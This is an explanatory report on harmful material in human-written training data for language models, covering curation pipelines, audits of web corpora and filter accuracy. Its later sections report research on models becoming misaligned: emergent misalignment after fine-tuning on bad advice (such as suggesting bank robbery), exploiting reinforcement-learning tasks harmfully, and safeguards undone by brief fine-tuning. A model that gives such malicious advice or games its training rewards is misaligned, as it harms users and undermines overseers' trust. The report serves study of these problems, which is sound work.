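# Dangerous and unethical content in human-written training data, and how much curation it calls for

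## Training stages, kinds of harmful content and kinds of curation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. It learns to do this from examples, mostly written by people, such as web pages, books, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. Image models learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions. Almost nobody produced this material for machines to learn from, and some of it is vile or dangerous, including racist abuse, fraud manuals and technical writing that could help someone hurt a great many people. Developers can remove such material before training, mark it, change it or outweigh it with something better. They call this work data curation, and researchers disagree about how much of it a safe model requires.

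### From forum post to trained model

Suppose someone writes a post on a public forum that describes an assault and praises the man who committed it. Whether the post is used to train a model depends on a long series of mostly mechanical steps. Few developers publish these steps in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the institute's Olmo 3 models in enough detail to follow the post through most of it.

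A harmful forum post can enter training data through Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from this source. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, which made up 0.9% of the pool. Rules about length removed another 40%, and further rules removed pages that were full of symbols, repeated themselves or were not in English. About 38.8 billion documents remained. A post of a few paragraphs in ordinary English passes all these filters if its forum is not on the blocklist. The team then deleted exact and near copies, which reduced the total to 9.7 billion. If other sites had reprinted the post, one version would remain.

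The team then used two classifiers, small models that label documents. One sorts each page into one of 24 topics, such as "Politics" or "Adult Content". The other scores quality by comparing the page with examples of good explanatory and conversational text, some of it from a Reddit forum. Within each topic, the team discarded the 40% of pages with the lowest scores and repeated the best pages up to seven times. This step may therefore remove the post if it is badly written, or repeat it in the training data if it is well written.

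The web-cleaning steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for Olmo 3 don't include a test for hateful or violent wording. This is not unusual. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that most pretraining relies on simple rules that remove only a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or with explicit profanity.

The remaining text forms the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Olmo 3's corpus held 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 76% of them from web pages. When training reaches the post, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the token the author used slightly more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all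 the tokens xₜ in the corpus. That expression has no term for whether a sentence is true or decent, so the procedure treats praise for an assault the same way as a recipe for soup.

Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If that text is the opening of an admiring post about violence, the model could plausibly continue in the same admiring tone.

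Many developers now add a shorter stage, midtraining, on selected or specialised material. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term "lacks a standard definition" and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training. Others call the stage annealing, including O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering that is important later in this report. In this reference, "base model" means the model after midtraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. Much of the material was mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, and other models had generated a large share of it. High-scoring pages from the general web crawl supplied a little over a fifth. The forum post is probably not in this data.

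Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 first imitated example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then trained on preference pairs (two answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled). Finally, it went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens in total, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrowed the Olmo recipe but left out the reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs.

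This stage is small but changes behaviour a lot. The largest Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 64.8 on the team's safety tests after supervised fine-tuning, and the version with the longest reinforcement learning scored 83.6. Post-training does not reuse the forum post, but it does add new human material, including about 300,000 examples from a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots. People also write or judge some of the data meant to teach good behaviour, and that data can have its own problems.

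### What "harmful data" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things.

Harmful content can be dangerous knowledge, meaning precise facts or procedures that could help someone cause serious harm, such as laboratory methods for making a virus spread more easily. This kind of writing is often polite and well edited, and much of it appears in scientific journals.

It can mean text that expresses cruelty or encourages it, like the forum post. Such text may teach the reader nothing technically useful.

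Harmful content can also mean text that depicts or discusses harm without promoting it, including most journalism about crime, most history of war and much literature.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, supply the usual names for the last two. They call a page toxic if it promotes or carries out a harm, topical if it reports, studies or debates one, and safe otherwise. They apply the scheme to five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. A tutorial on ethical hacking and clinical guidelines on eating disorders count as topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web and a forum that celebrates anorexia count as toxic. By their labels, toxic pages make up roughly 2 to 4% of the web collections they sampled.

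The distinction depends on what the writer is doing with the words, so the words alone do not settle it. The sentence "He had it coming" could appear in four different texts. A news report quotes the attacker saying it because the court heard it. A novelist may give it to a narrator who believes it and whom nobody in the book corrects. A medical page about domestic violence cites it as the kind of remark that keeps victims from seeking help. A recruitment tract prints it beneath a photograph of the injured man and invites the reader to join in next time. Only the tract is toxic, but a list of forbidden phrases would treat all four alike. The novel is hard to classify because its author may well intend the reader to recoil but does not state that intention in the text.

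Real filters often run into this problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters that developers use on pretraining data. One sentence flagged for removal came from a review that praised two queer characters as the most compelling in the work, using words that can also be slurs. Human readers would have kept it. The Olmo team had a milder version of the same problem with personal data in PDFs. A name beside an employer is unremarkable on a conference paper but private on a bank statement, so the team based its rules on the type of document and whether that type is meant for the public.

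Dangerous knowledge appears in both the toxic and topical classes. A page that tells hospital staff the fatal dose of a common drug is topical by intent, but a poisoner could use the same information. Sorting by intent therefore lets through almost everything that worries a biosecurity specialist. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without knowledge of weapons-relevant biology, so they sorted by subject instead and did not exempt documents with a respectable scientific purpose.

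A similar distinction applies to the model, between its knowledge and its propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in some way. A model can insult people with ordinary English and an inclination to do so, but to explain how to grow a pathogen it must have learned the relevant facts somewhere. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that this difference determines what curation can do, which would explain why experiments on the two kinds of filtering had such different results. They argue that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents can remove the knowledge, while propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests do not require precise knowledge. Two later overviews, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), interpret the evidence similarly.

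### Four ways to curate

The most familiar kind of curation is filtering, in which developers use a rule or a classifier to choose what to leave out of training. The rule can be as crude as a list of words. O'Brien and colleagues used both methods, keeping documents with fewer than two terms from a blocklist and running a trained classifier on the rest. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight broad strategies for keeping harmful material out. These ranged from training only on trusted sources to an unexplained statement that the developer had followed its own safety policy. They found no mention of any strategy for ten of the models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

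Labelling keeps the document and records what kind it is. The label can go into the training text as a marker or into a separate file for use at a later step. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that Meta detected toxic text in this way for Llama 3 without deleting it, and used the information later in its process.

Rewriting alters a document but keeps part of its content. The forum post might become a short account of the assault that also explains what is wrong with admiring it. Developers already rewrite training data on a large scale to improve its quality. The Olmo team had another model rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion cleaner tokens, and the technique is not limited to mathematics.

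Adding documents keeps the post in the training data and supplements it with other material, such as discussions of why violence is wrong or examples of an AI system declining to help with it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* examines how early in pretraining this safety material should appear.

All of these except adding depend on finding the harmful documents first. Two numbers measure how well a filter does this: precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that are flagged. Suppose 40 pages in a collection of 1,000 are toxic, and a filter flags 50 pages, of which 30 are toxic. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. The developer loses 20 harmless pages and trains on 10 toxic ones. A stricter setting would usually catch more of those 10 but also remove more harmless pages. If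 toxic pages got through at the same rate in Olmo 3's final mix, its 3.15 billion web documents would include more than 30 million toxic pages.

Classifiers' measured precision and recall vary a good deal with the subject. Olmo 3's classifier for the "Adult Content" topic had a precision of 89% and a recall of 57%, so its label was usually right, but it missed more than four in ten adult pages. The classifier that Mendu and colleagues built on GPT-4o had precision and recall near 90% on toxic sexual content, but 73% precision and 61% recall on hate and violence. They attribute the drop to news pages that quote hateful statements in order to report them.

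Both numbers also depend on someone's judgement of which pages are harmful. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, two linguistics students weighed the harm of keeping each of 500 sentences against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, so by their judgement the filters' precision was under 12%. Precision on ordinary web text is probably higher, because the researchers deliberately favoured sentences on which the automated systems disagreed when sampling. The students also disagreed with each other on about one sentence in seven.

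### How much cleaning?

This report covers whether the human origin of training data makes models dangerous and, if so, how much of that data people must clean. Many researchers take the danger as given. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* that toxic data absorbed in pretraining leaves dangerous characteristics in a model's "genetic makeup".

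If that is right, the simple answer is to remove all harmful content before training starts, since a model cannot repeat a recipe that was never in its training data. This also relies less on post-training, which may only cover up what the model learned earlier. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of further training have been enough to undo existing safeguards on models whose weights anyone can download.

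The opposite approach is to leave harmful material in the training data and correct the model afterwards. Its defenders doubt that anyone can filter trillions of tokens without also removing useful journalism and medical writing. Some also argue that a model needs examples of cruelty in its training data to recognise it and refuse to take part.

Developers often both filter pretraining data and train models for safety. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the pretraining corpus. They also trained a separate version of the model on safety principles and merged its behaviour into the final model. According to the report, future training will include filters for individual harms.

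## How much harmful material human-written web data contains

Web pages supply most of a pretraining corpus, so how much cleaning it needs depends on what is on the web. The most detailed count for English comes from Mendu and colleagues, who proposed the toxic and topical labels. They took a million pages from each of three collections: Common Crawl itself; C4, a cleaned English extract that Google researchers made from a single 2019 crawl; and FineWeb, a much larger cleaned extract from the AI company Hugging Face. They wrote a prompt that explained the labels, refined it against pages that two specialists had labelled by hand, and had GPT-4o apply it to all three million pages.

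By this method, toxic pages made up 4.1% of Common Crawl, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. The table below shows the percentage of pages with each type of harm. A page can count under several harms, so a column can add up to slightly more than its total.

| Harm | Common Crawl, toxic | C4, toxic | FineWeb, toxic | Common Crawl, topical | C4, topical | FineWeb, topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
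| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Any harm | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

With a million pages sampled per collection, sampling error changes these totals by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. GPT-4o's mistakes matter more. On the hand-labelled pages, it had 87% precision and 79% recall for toxic content.

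Extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts account for 91% of the toxic self-harm pages. Smuggling (47%) and hacking (33%) are the most common subjects under illegal activities. Most of the toxic sexual pages in Common Crawl are plain pornography, while about half of those in C4 and FineWeb are milder pages that describe people in sexualised terms.

### Why the cleaned collections still contain toxic pages

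C4 excludes every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. Judging by the table, this filter worked well on pornography but had little effect on other harmful content. Toxic sexual pages are 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while the other four harms add up to about 2.1% of Common Crawl and 1.9% of C4. (The two samples come from different crawls, so the comparison is not exact.) A page can recommend starvation or explain how to launder money without using a swear word. One of the toxic examples that Mendu and colleagues give is a guide to vomiting without being noticed, on a website that appears to be about soundproofing homes. A simple filter on web addresses or words would not catch it.

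FineWeb's toxic share is almost as high as that of the raw crawl, even though Mendu and colleagues write that FineWeb, like C4, filters out hateful and sexual keywords. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe no such step in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They blocked the addresses of known adult sites and then applied rules about the form of the text. They borrowed some rules from C4, but the ones they name concern things like very short pages, placeholder text and curly brackets. They acknowledge in their documentation that "a significant number of documents" in the final dataset could count as toxic or harmful.

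One rule about form discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another discards it if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules catch menus, product lists and strings of search keywords, but a well-punctuated essay in favour of starvation passes both. Penedo and colleagues chose their rules by training small models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing the models' scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge. None of those tests measures toxicity, so nothing in the selection process counted against a fluent toxic page.

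Removing junk also raises the share of everything that remains. Suppose 1,000 raw pages include 20 toxic essays and 500 shopping pages. Removing the shopping pages leaves 20 toxic essays among 500 pages, which doubles the toxic share from 2% to 4%. Something like this probably happened to FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues ran a topic classifier over the three collections and found more shopping sites in Common Crawl, and more news, health and law in the two cleaned ones. The address blocklist helped bring toxic sexual pages down to 0.9% in FineWeb, but the share of toxic self-harm pages is nearly twice that of the raw crawl, and the share of topical self-harm pages is three times as high.

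The toxic share is therefore a poor measure of how well a filter works. FineWeb could contain far fewer toxic pages than the crawls it came from and still have nearly the same percentage of them.

Penedo and colleagues also made a smaller collection, FineWeb-Edu, by keeping only pages that a classifier rated as educational. The models they trained on ordinary FineWeb predicted text from 4chan, Gab and misogynist forums better than those they trained on FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that ordinary FineWeb contains more writing of this kind, but the comparison doesn't measure how much.

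### How the estimate moves with the definition

Earlier audits reported quite different numbers. *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) used three detectors to look for hate speech in 5.8 million pages from a late-2020 Common Crawl release. A simple statistical classifier flagged 4.02% of pages, a neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24%, and a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%.

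The last figure depends on how many terms from the list a page must contain to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano required at least three. The share would have been 17.78% with a threshold of one term and 1.16% with a threshold of ten. For sexual content, the share of pages fell from 2.36% with a threshold of one term to 0.73% with a threshold of ten.

The three detectors' totals were all around 5%, but the detectors often flagged different pages. The word list found racial slurs, while the statistical classifier also picked up debates about racial supremacy and racist conspiracy theories. Many of the neural network's hits were pornographic sites that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups.

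Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2% of Common Crawl, less than a twentieth of any of those three totals. Adding their topical pages brings it to 1.4%. GPT-4o missed some hateful pages on the test set, but far too few to explain the gap. More likely, the two teams counted different things. Mendu and colleagues asked whether a whole page promotes hatred or violence, whereas the older detectors responded to hateful language anywhere, including in quotations and in ordinary uses of ambiguous words.

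Luccioni and Viviano also found an earlier example of the FineWeb pattern when they tested a popular quality filter, which scores a page by how well a language model trained on Wikipedia predicts its text. Of the best-scoring third of pages, 0.42% contained three or more sexual terms, compared with 1.36% of the full sample. But hateful text can be well written, and the neural network's figure for hate speech in the best-scoring third was 5.77%, slightly higher than in the full sample.

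In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran two toxicity detectors over ten corpora. In C4, a classifier flagged 5.75% of documents, but a word list flagged only 0.01%. C4's makers had already used a word list to delete pages, so a second one had almost nothing left to find. A developer who checks a corpus with the same kind of tool that cleaned it can therefore wrongly conclude that it is clean.

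### Searching a whole corpus

Sampling can miss small clusters of very bad pages. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) instead built a search engine that lets an auditor look up a phrase in training data and read the pages where it occurs. It covers 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb2, FineWeb's multilingual counterpart. The researchers also ran trial searches on parts of FineWeb-Edu.

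However, a page can match a search without being harmful. In their search of FineWeb-Edu for the phrase "vaccines cause autism", the top five exact matches included a page that claims Japanese data prove it, several pages about court cases on the question, and a joke that answers it with "No". The tool is useful for finding pages and investigating a specific worry, but its hit counts are not estimates of how common harmful pages are.

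*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, an open Swiss language model. About 1.25 billion English documents contained at least one term from a dictionary of slurs and abusive language. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most frequent English terms concern sex, and in other languages words for "dying" and "killing" are near the top. Removing all those documents would cripple the model. About three million English documents mentioned a substance from a list related to chemical weapons, but the list includes glycerine and nitric acid, which have many ordinary uses. More worryingly, rare compounds with a clear connection to weapons turned up in substantial numbers outside English, where cleaning is usually weaker.

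### Other languages

Mendu and colleagues studied only English, and a recent audit suggests that their percentages may not hold for Chinese. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, examined the Chinese part of Common Crawl in six yearly snapshots, along with 11 open Chinese collections. They sampled each source and applied the algorithm that builds a language model's vocabulary. The algorithm merges characters that often occur together into single tokens, so stock phrases from spam sites become tokens. A model then sorted the tokens into categories using web search results.

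Adult content accounted for 24.73% of the 2021 snapshot, 28.01% in 2024 and 68.72% in 2026. Zhang and colleagues calculated these shares from tokens with at least three Chinese characters, not from pages. Most ordinary Chinese words have one or two characters, while spam phrases are long and repeated often, so this measure probably overstates the problem compared with a count of pages. The comparison between collections is more informative, since all of them went through the same procedure. Adult content made up 76.1% of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a broad multilingual collection. In five collections whose makers concentrated on Chinese, trusted sources or text quality, all unwanted content together, including gambling, gaming and video spam, came to less than 1%, which suggests that careful cleaning makes a very large difference.

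Curation also has to be repeated. Of the 106,671 unwanted tokens that Zhang and colleagues found in the 11 collections, 96% appeared in only one. In Common Crawl, the vocabulary of adult and gambling sites changed quickly from year to year, so a list of forbidden words soon goes out of date.

Most languages have no comparable audit. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. Many of the smallest datasets consist almost entirely of text from the Bible or Wikipedia, which presumably limits how much harmful material they contain. The amount is more uncertain for languages that are larger than these but still unaudited. Apertus's developers, who took multilingual data unusually seriously, had toxicity classifiers for nine languages and left the data for smaller languages as it was.

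### Images and captions

Image models learn from collections that are harder to inspect. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M, a public set of about 414 million web images with captions. Searches for ordinary words such as "aunty" or "Latina" returned images from pornographic sites, and some results depicted rape.

The search tool might have been at fault, so Birhane and colleagues also checked the captions directly. The word "Desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, appeared in 34,516 of them. In 34.1% of these cases, the caption or web address also contained one of seven words such as "porn" or "hot". The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". This test is crude, since "hot" could describe food, and three hand-picked words can't represent the whole collection, which LAION's team estimated to be less than 1% explicit. But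 it's hard to be confident in that estimate, because the team's automatic labelling marked 79% of the suspect "Desi" images as unlikely to be explicit.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a larger successor, LAION-5B, contained links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a version without the known links.

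### What a 2% share amounts to

FineWeb has about 15 trillion tokens. If 2% of them came from toxic pages, that would be 300 billion tokens, roughly the length of two million novels. At the 3.9% that Mendu and colleagues measured, it would be 585 billion, or 13 times the text used in all of Olmo 3's post-training.

This conversion assumes that toxic pages are as long as other pages, which nobody has established. Length varies widely between kinds of text. Elazar and colleagues found a median of 227 tokens per document in C4 and more than 4,500 in a collection of scientific papers. If toxic pages are half as long as the average page, the 300 billion becomes 150 billion.

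Outsiders can't make even this rough calculation for the leading commercial models. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on another open corpus, OpenAI said that GPT-4's pretraining data came from the internet and third-party providers, and that the company used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content. OpenAI did not give the size of the corpus. Its filters may have left much less toxic text than FineWeb has, or they may have removed mainly pornography, as C4's word list did.

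These audits also do not establish how the toxic pages affect a model. That would require training one model on the original data and another on a cleaned version, which Mendu and colleagues leave for future work. The share of toxic pages may not be the right thing to measure. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report raw counts because earlier research suggests that a model's memory of a fact depends on how many times the fact occurs in training, not on its proportion of the corpus. If so, doubling a corpus by adding clean text would halve the toxic share, but the model could still memorise the same dangerous instructions.

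## How training on human text makes a model able and inclined to produce harmful text

Some of what a model learns from toxic pages follows directly from the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its data.

### Why imitation copies the vices too

For a single document x, the loss (the sum that pretraining minimises) comes to −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole document. Let q(x) be the probability of drawing that document from the data. The expected loss is then −Σ q(x) log p(x), which splits into two parts:

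−Σ q(x) log p(x) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The term −Σ q(x) log q(x) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable human writing is and does not depend on the model. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals q for every document. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing the model closer to the data. A model with the lowest possible loss would produce abuse exactly as often as people did, and in the same contexts.

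Suppose nine in ten sentences that begin "My neighbour is" end with something friendly, and the rest end with an insult. A model that matches these proportions has an average loss of 0.325 (using natural logarithms). A model that gives the insult a probability of only 1% has an average loss of 0.470, so training would raise that probability towards 10%.

Real models never reach the optimum because their size and data are limited, but training still pushes them toward it. It also pushes them to adapt to context. A model that blended all its sources into one mildly rude style would predict badly, because surgical notes aren't rude at all and racist forums are extremely rude. To predict well, a model has to infer from the first few lines what kind of writer produced them. It learns to continue both the notes and the forum posts, and the opening largely determines which kind of text it produces.

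### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 (2%) are hostile. A sneering remark about immigrants opens 1,000 of the hostile documents (50%). It also opens 490 of the other 98,000 (0.5%), because journalists and historians quote it. If a model reproduces the statistics of this corpus and is prompted with the remark, it will continue with hostile text about 67% of the time (1,000 out of 1,490). A hostile continuation is likely, even though few of the documents are hostile, because the remark is a hundred times as common in those documents as in the rest.

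Now suppose a filter removes 79% of the hostile documents, the recall that Mendu and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on toxic pages. That leaves 210 hostile documents that open with the remark, alongside the same 490 harmless ones, so the chance of a hostile continuation is now 210 out of 700, or 30%. The filter has cut the hostile share of the corpus almost fivefold, but the risk after this prompt by only slightly more than half. To bring the risk down to 5%, it would have to catch about 97% of the hostile documents.

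The filter's false alarms can raise the chance of a hostile continuation. At the 87% precision that Mendu and colleagues measured, the filter would also remove about 236 harmless documents. If 200 of these were news reports and histories that open with the remark, only 290 of them would remain, and that chance would be 210 out of 500, or 42%. This is a realistic worry because classifiers tend to confuse quoting hatred with promoting it.

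The example leaves out a lot. It sorts documents into two distinct types and assumes that the filter catches every kind of hostile document equally well, although blatant ones are probably easier to catch. A real model also generalises from related text, so it might continue the remark in a hostile way even if no hostile document in the corpus contained those exact words. Most people don't open with a sneering remark, and after an opening that is equally common in both types of document, the chance of hostility in the unfiltered corpus is just 2%. The example also ignores post-training.

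### Toxic text from ordinary prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often early language models produce abusive text in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and gave the first half of each to five models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each model generated 25 short continuations of every half-sentence, and an automatic detector scored the continuations for abusive language.

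When the prompt was not toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. With toxic prompts, it ranged from 82% to 90%. The chance that any single continuation was toxic was lower. For GPT-2, the figure for non-toxic prompts was 48%, which would be about 2.6% per continuation if every prompt carried the same risk.

The prompt mattered a great deal. One of the five models, CTRL, ran with a marker that calls for text in the style of Wikipedia. With only that marker as a prompt, it was much less toxic than the others. When it had to continue half a sentence from the web, its figure for non-toxic prompts was 44%, not far below theirs.

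These comparisons can't separate the effect of the training data from everything else that differs between models. Gehman and colleagues therefore trained GPT-2 further on about 150,000 documents. When they used non-toxic documents, its 48% fell to 23%. When they used toxic ones, it rose to 77%. Simply blocking a list of swear words at the time of writing brought it down only to 43%. The detector has known biases, such as overrating text that mentions minorities, but those could hardly produce a gap as large as the one between 23% and 77%. (Later experiments, which vary the share of text from the forum 4chan during pretraining itself, come up in the section on filtering violent and hateful content.)

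Even after the further training on clean text, nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts still led to something toxic within 25 tries.

### What post-training leaves in place

Nobody deploys a raw base model as a chatbot today, and modern assistants rarely insult people unprompted. Post-training is much of the reason, but it probably doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. The procedure doesn't require the model to lose the ability to continue a racist tract, and few of the training examples would show whether it still can.

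In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, develop this idea. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that tools for reading a base model's internal activity usually still work after post-training, which suggests that the model keeps most of its earlier concepts. They also cite research that found a direction in models' internal activity separating assistant-like characters from others. This direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. However, they caution that the concepts that survive from pretraining may simply be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

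Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that most of a model's ability to produce harmful text is already there before fine-tuning. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open chat models on ordinary instruction data mixed with a small set of harmful examples. The share of test items on which the models misbehaved rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama 2, from 1.3% to 99.2% for Qwen2.5, and from 11.4% to 100% for Llama 3. So few examples could hardly have taught the models everything in those answers. The researchers also traced the harmful answers back to the planted examples, which made up at least 98% of the 100 training examples ranked most likely to be responsible in each model. However, they had planted those examples themselves and knew what to look for, and nobody has a comparable record of the harmful text in a pretraining corpus.

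Findings like these lie behind the warning in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) that safety training confined to post-training may remain "shallow and fragile".

Safety training can still be useful even if it only covers up harmful tendencies. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examines how it affects later reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already produces now and then. In one test environment, two base models with about seven billion parameters learned to exploit the task in harmful ways about as much as the smallest chat models did. Safety-trained chat models of the same size as the base models did so little or not at all, apparently because they almost never tried the harmful behaviour and so were never rewarded for it.

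### Emergent misalignment

Harmful tendencies can surface in a model even after fine-tuning on data that has little to do with cruelty. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

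Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced emergent misalignment at OpenAI with other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any field produced broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct ones did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice produced a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

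To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Each feature tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. They looked for features that became more active after the bad fine-tuning, then tested them by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. The most influential feature made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened, and made the misaligned versions behave better when weakened. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

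Their explanation relies on the same loss function as before, which in fine-tuning reinforces whatever makes the bad answers more probable. A model could learn each wrong fact about brakes or medicine separately. But if it has already learned to write as someone who gives harmful advice on purpose, strengthening that character makes all the bad answers more probable at once. It also strengthens the character's other habits, such as enthusiasm for bank robbery. In the worked example, a hostile remark made a hostile writer more probable for one document. Fine-tuning on bad answers has a similar effect, but it persists across conversations because it changes the model's weights.

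After the same fine-tuning, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, so prior safety training gave no clear protection. When reinforcement learning instead rewarded wrong answers, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. This fits the idea that safety training mainly affects what a model tries.

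Nearly all of this bad data was machine-written. Wang and colleagues also trained models on human-written data, including insecure code from real projects and poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of these models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. Fewer than 1% of the coherent models' answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active in them. Flawed human data therefore did not have the same effect as machine-written bad advice, even though the persona seemed to come from human writing.

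### Tracing the villain to the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues investigated this puzzle in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), using four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. First they fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice that Claude had written. Afterwards, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to a standard set of open-ended questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice from the same fields, at most 0.42% were.

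The harmful advice strengthened features related to jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. When the researchers steered each model with about 30 promising features, one at a time, about a fifth of the features caused misalignment.

The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Steering could also reverse misalignment. Weakening a Gemma 2 feature for megalomaniac declarations cut misaligned answers from 17–28% to below 1%. The effect varied by model, though. Steering with Qwen2.5's strongest feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than fine-tuning did.

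Vetter and colleagues then looked for the likely origin of these features. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the team instead used one million web pages from the Olmo 3 corpus, spread evenly over its 24 topics. For each of 23 features, they ranked the pages by how strongly each page activated the feature. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and submission, first-person accounts of abuse, and reports in which vigilantes present violence as self-defence. Mockery on almost any subject activated the features related to sarcasm. Many of the pages were blog posts, opinion pieces or character descriptions from fan sites.

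Neither a fan site's summary of a villain nor a survivor's account of abuse promotes harm. Many such pages would count as topical or safe under Mendu and colleagues' labels, so a filter for toxic pages would leave them in. If the persona comes from these pages, filtering out toxic text would not remove the persona.

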